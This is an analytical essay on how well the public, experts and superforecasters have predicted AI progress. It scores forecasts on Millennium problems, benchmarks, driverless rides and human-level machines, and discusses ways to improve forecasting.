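The record of the public's accuracy depends on which questions pollsters asked, and they tend to ask about whatever is in the news. Evans and Saad mention that two years before the 1998 poll, scientists cloned Dolly the sheep and the alien-invasion film *Independence Day* came out. The poll asked about both cures and aliens. Pollsters also ask some questions about people's moods instead of their forecasts, and no outcome can prove those answers right or wrong. When the Elway Poll asked 405 people in Washington State in 2005 about the world of 2025, 63 percent called themselves optimistic, according to Post Alley's *What We Thought the Future Would Be* (2025).

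Reporters then choose which answers to repeat. At the end of 2025, CNN (2025) described some of the 1998 answers as "surprisingly prescient", and Mediaite's *'Deadly New Disease'* (2025) used that phrase in its headline. Radio New Zealand ran the CNN story, by Edwards-Levy (2025), under a headline about what Americans "got right". The story was fairer than these headlines, because it listed wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

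The score depends heavily on which predictions are counted. Four of the hits in CNN's story (the Black president, the new disease, and the public's doubts about space travel and aliens) have a combined Brier score of 0.08, which would be excellent. The three misses it listed (the woman president, the cure for cancer and living to 100) score 0.39, which is worse than giving every event a 50% chance. A reader who saw only one of the two lists would overestimate or underestimate how well the public can predict events 27 years ahead.

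Even a complete list of poll answers leaves out developments that nobody thought to ask about. Evans and Saad's account of the 1998 poll includes no question about smartphones, social media or chatbots. If the public underestimates technology in the long run, the evidence would be in developments like these, so old polls can't provide it.

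## How accurate the public has been about AI so far

Most public forecasts about AI concern 2028 or later, so few have reached their dates. AI has already helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, an event that LEAP's members thought unlikely before 2030. Some other forecasts about mathematics and coding look too low. It is too early to judge forecasts of how widely people will use AI, or the American public's 2018 forecast of human-level machines by 2028.

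### The Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, the experts' median answers were 10, 20 and 60 percent, and the public's forecasts were largely similar.

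AI needed only 14 months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified that both the statement and the proof are correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

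*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the problem in its title was the second Millennium problem solved that autumn, after OpenAI released a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids.

LEAP's question has no official answer yet. For a "yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute must first credibly report that an AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Five expert mathematicians then vote on whether AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If the institute makes no such report by a deadline, the answer for that deadline is "no".

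The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but said that mathematicians still had to reach a rigorous human understanding of the proof. It also defended the institute's "unhurried" way of evaluating solutions. This statement may or may not count as a report that a solution has been found. The table shows the Brier score of the experts' median forecasts in each case.

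| Deadline | Median expert forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the Clay Mathematics Institute takes more than a year to report a solution, people who thought AI couldn't produce one by 2027 will get excellent scores. "Yes" should count as the right answer for all three dates when judging what people believed about AI. By that standard, even the more hopeful experts did badly on the first deadline. Nine in ten experts gave a probability of 44.5 percent or less, and a forecast of 44.5 percent scores 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

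All three scores come from one event, though. A single miss can't show that a group is badly calibrated, because things with a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen.

The reasons people gave are more revealing. According to Murphy and colleagues, many of those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At a steady rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one more within $t$ years is

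$$1 - e^{-t/25}$$

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by the end of 2030 and 46 percent by the end of 2040. The first two figures are almost exactly the experts' medians. We don't know how many experts reasoned this way, but those medians are what we'd expect from someone who thought AI would barely change the pace of mathematics.

Others with low forecasts argued that 2027 was almost impossible, whatever AI could do, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and payment. But LEAP asked about a report of a solution and didn't mention payment.

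Many people with high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and would do so within "a year or year and a half". The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI solved it first, about 20 months after he spoke. People who believed him were still much closer to the truth than people who dismissed his remark as corporate talk. One expert instead quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

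Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, as it requires an AI "operating independently" to solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The question remains open after Alpöge's proof because he guided Claude through months of work.

### Forecasts that look too low

The public's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2030 was 50 percent, which is probably too low already. Only 6 percent of the public expected a score of 90 percent or more. The question leaves out the benchmark's hardest tier, and models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can almost certainly solve more than half of the remaining problems. Because the question asks for the highest score achieved by the deadline, a forecast that is already too low will stay too low. If the best score is 90 percent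 or higher, the public's median will be at least 40 points too low, and the experts' median of 75 percent will be at least 15 points too low.

Experts have also underestimated AI's progress in coding. In November and December 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute summarized that survey in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent.

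The jump is less dramatic than it sounds because the test is small. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the hard set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The median expert in effect expected models to solve two problems in 2026 and five in 2030. GPT-5.2 reached five about five years early by solving four more problems than its rivals.

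The public may also have given too much weight to the slow scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues, since models had already passed its software milestone by late 2026. But the scenario covers robots too, and a panel of experts could still choose it in 2030 if robots improve slowly.

### Work hours and driverless rides

It's harder to judge the accuracy of the public's forecasts of AI use. The public expects generative AI to assist with 10 percent of American work hours in 2030, but even the starting point is uncertain. The study that LEAP relied on estimated from workers' own reports that the share was between 1.6 and 6.6 percent in late 2024. To reach 10 percent, use would have to grow about sixfold from the low end of that range, or by about 50 percent from the high end.

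Driverless rides are easier to count. LEAP's starting figure of 0.27 percent comes from dividing the rides of Waymo, the only company then offering them in the United States, by all American ride-hailing trips. Waymo was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. If the total number of trips stays the same and driverless rides grow at a steady rate, each group's forecast for 2030 implies a figure for the end of 2026:

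| Group | Share of trips in 2030 | Rides double every | Weekly rides in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 13 months | 750,000 |
| Public | 12% | 11 months | 850,000 |
| Experts | 20% | 10 months | 1,000,000 |

These figures are so close together that even an exact count of this month's rides would be little help in judging which group is right. A year or two of unusually fast or slow expansion could easily change the ranking. The gaps will be large by 2030 because small differences in growth rate compound.

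The public may have made the opposite mistake on LEAP's question about AI-discovered drugs, where it expected more of them in 2027 than experts did. If regulators approve none in time, the public will have been more overoptimistic than the experts.

### Human-level machines by 2028

In 2018, the median American gave machines a 54 percent chance of doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028. Whether that forecast now looks reasonable depends mostly on how we interpret that standard.

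The case for it depends on the phrase "median human". The median adult can't translate a contract, write an app or prepare a company's accounts, so a machine doesn't need to match professionals to pass those parts of the test. AI models can now do software tasks that take a skilled person days. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. If the survey had asked only about computer work, there would be a good argument that machines had already passed or were about to.

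The forecast will probably turn out wrong, because its definition covers "almost all tasks" and didn't exclude physical work. The median human can make a bed, load a van or carry a tray through a crowded restaurant, and robots can't yet do most such jobs reliably in unfamiliar places. AI also still struggles with some office work that depends on judgment. Machines would have to improve very quickly at both within two years to meet the definition as most people would read it. But "almost all" has no agreed threshold, so people could still disagree in 2029 about whether the forecast was right.

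Whatever happens, the public's median forecast won't score very well or very badly:

| Forecast in 2018 | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (a quarter of respondents said this or less) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 54% (the median) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 70% (a quarter of respondents said this or more) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

A person who in 2018 gave a 54 percent chance over ten years shouldn't give the same figure now, because eight of those years have passed. If the yearly chance was constant, the chance for the last two years is only about 14 percent. To justify a higher figure, the person would have to think that recent progress has made the next two years much more promising than the average year since 2018. That is reasonable, but it is a new forecast and shouldn't count toward the accuracy of the old one.

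Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, later gave a date similar to the public's 2018 forecast. He predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". If he is roughly right, the public's forecast will have been more accurate than those of most AI researchers at the time, but it would be hard to attribute this to skill without knowing why people answered as they did.

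### Was the public worse than the experts?

Like the public, superforecasters and experts have misjudged AI progress. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both groups made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Murphy and colleagues note that both significantly underestimated how far AI would get by 2025.

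In 2025, Kučinskas and colleagues compared the forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters had given AI about a 9 percent chance of reaching the level it did on a benchmark of competition mathematics, 7 percent on one of general knowledge and 20 percent on one of reading long texts. Experts had given it chances of 21, 25 and 44 percent. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

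Three of the questions that LEAP put to both experts and the public now have fairly clear outcomes. Every group underestimated AI progress on all three, and the public was further off than the others on two. On the Millennium problems, all the groups were about equally wrong. On FrontierMath, the public's forecast was lower than the experts' and so further from what AI can now do. On when AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, the experts' forecast was about three years too late and the public's was about ten years too late.

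That isn't strong evidence that the public is worse at forecasting AI in general. All three questions are about mathematics or software, where AI has advanced fastest. When progress beats everyone's expectations, the group that expects the most scores best, even if its members have no particular insight. The three questions therefore provide weaker evidence than three independent ones would. If progress in driverless cars or drug discovery is disappointing, the public's lower expectations could prove more accurate.

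In 2022, superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did and scored worse. In 2026, they gave an earlier date than experts did for AI completing eight-hour tasks, and came closest. Their view of AI had evidently changed in those four years, though their general forecasting skill hadn't changed much.

### Sorting the public by past accuracy

Many members of LEAP's public panel already had accuracy scores from the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues used these scores to check whether better forecasters expect different things from AI. They first removed 35 members of the public who rushed through the surveys and wrote almost nothing to explain their answers.

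The scores come from forecasts of quantities, and lower scores are better. The penalty for a person's middle estimate depends only on how far off it was. For the value that a person thinks has a 25 percent chance of being too high, the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount, which encourages people to give the value they really believe.

Murphy and colleagues then correlated these scores with the forecasts on each LEAP question and found correlations from −0.20 to 0.27. Even in the strongest case, people's rank on past accuracy explained only about 7 percent of the variation in their rank on the forecast.

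The weak patterns that did appear give little reason to rely on the best forecasters. Less accurate members tended to expect faster progress on Millennium problems, driverless rides, drug discovery and electricity use, while more accurate members tended to expect it on investment in AI and the use of AI companions. In mathematics, the members with the worse record were a little closer to what happened.

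They may have been right by accident. A careless forecaster is more likely to give a round number such as 50 percent. For an event that most people think unlikely, that raises the answer, and a higher answer is more accurate if the event happens. Another possibility is that people who are good at questions about elections and prices learn to expect little change, a habit that works badly with AI. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations.

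Accurate benchmark forecasts also aren't direct evidence of whose long-range forecasts to trust. People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But someone may expect AI to ace every test and still think that human-level machines are decades away, because tests leave out most of what makes jobs hard. When AI does ace the tests, that person's benchmark forecasts will look as accurate as an enthusiast's.

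### Do people change their forecasts?

The clearest change in forecasts between surveys taken before and after ChatGPT's release was among AI researchers. Their estimate of when machines will be able to do every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. Other advances in AI also appeared between the two surveys, so the change may not be due to ChatGPT alone.

The best evidence on the public is more recent and shows much less change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's public panel barely changed its view of AI's impact by 2040, and its median for the rapid scenario hardly moved. These surveys all came before the solutions to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, so they don't measure how people reacted to those results.

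How much a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should change a person's forecast depends on how much more likely she thinks the proof was in a world headed for rapid progress than in any other. Suppose she gives rapid progress by 2030 a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If she thinks the proof was three times as likely in a world headed for rapid progress, she should multiply her odds by three, to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43 percent. If she thinks the proof is no evidence of whether robots can fix plumbing, she should multiply by one and stay at 20 percent. A person who hasn't changed her forecast may not have heard the news, or may have decided that it concerns a different kind of ability.

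Hearing other people's arguments doesn't reliably bring forecasts together either. In the 2022 tournament, participants had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words over several months, but superforecasters and experts still disagreed at the end. They were far more engaged than a typical survey respondent, so a headline or a paragraph of background in a poll is unlikely to settle disagreements among the public.

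LEAP plans to ask its recurring questions once a year. Because it surveys the same people each time, researchers will be able to see who revised their forecasts after the events of late 2026, and whether the revisions were more accurate. A poll that draws a new sample each year can only show that the average changed.

### Training, averaging and feedback

Brief training helps people make ordinary forecasts. In the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters, Chang and colleagues gave volunteers less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. They reported in 2016 that, over four years, the trained volunteers' Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy, were 6 to 11 percent better than those of people without training. Practice also helped. The questions were about world politics, and most had an answer within a year.

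An improvement of that size wouldn't have made the forecasts about Millennium problems accurate. Reducing a score of 0.81 by 10 percent gives 0.73, equivalent to raising a forecast from 10 percent to about 15 percent. Training teaches people to look up how often similar things have happened, and many of the low forecasters did that on this question.

Averaging is cheaper, and it can't make the score worse than that of the typical person in the group. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of $N$ forecasts $p_i$ and $o$ is the outcome, then

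$$(\bar{p}-o)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the score of the average forecast. The first term on the right is the average of everyone's scores, and the second measures how much people disagree. So the more people disagree, the more averaging helps.

LEAP's experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter at 30 percent or less and another quarter at 81 percent or more. Two people at 30 and 81 percent would score an average of 0.26 if the answer turned out to be yes, and averaging their forecasts would improve that to 0.20. For 2027, a quarter of the experts were at 3 percent or less and another quarter at 20 percent or more. Averaging forecasts of 3 and 20 percent would improve the score only from 0.79 to 0.78, because both were far too low and averaging doesn't remove an error that people share.

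Averaged forecasts also tend to be too close to 50 percent. If two people each say 70 percent for different reasons, someone who knew both reasons could sensibly say more than 70. Statisticians therefore sometimes move the average further from 50 percent. On the 2027 question, that would have moved it toward zero and made it even less accurate.

Murphy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people forecast more accurately when they were paid for accuracy under a rule like the Brier score. They warn that large prizes for only the top few can backfire, because someone who wants to finish first may do better with an extreme forecast than with an honest one.

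Feedback is the hardest of these to apply to ten-year questions, because someone who makes a forecast in 2026 can't learn from it until 2036. LEAP tries to get around this by mixing long-range questions with others that resolve within a year or two. It also pays for accuracy, shows people historical data and reports the middle of many answers. None of its ten-year questions has reached its deadline, so its results don't yet show how much any of these methods improves ten-year forecasts, or whether members of the public who learn from their short-range mistakes about AI make better forecasts about the 2030s.
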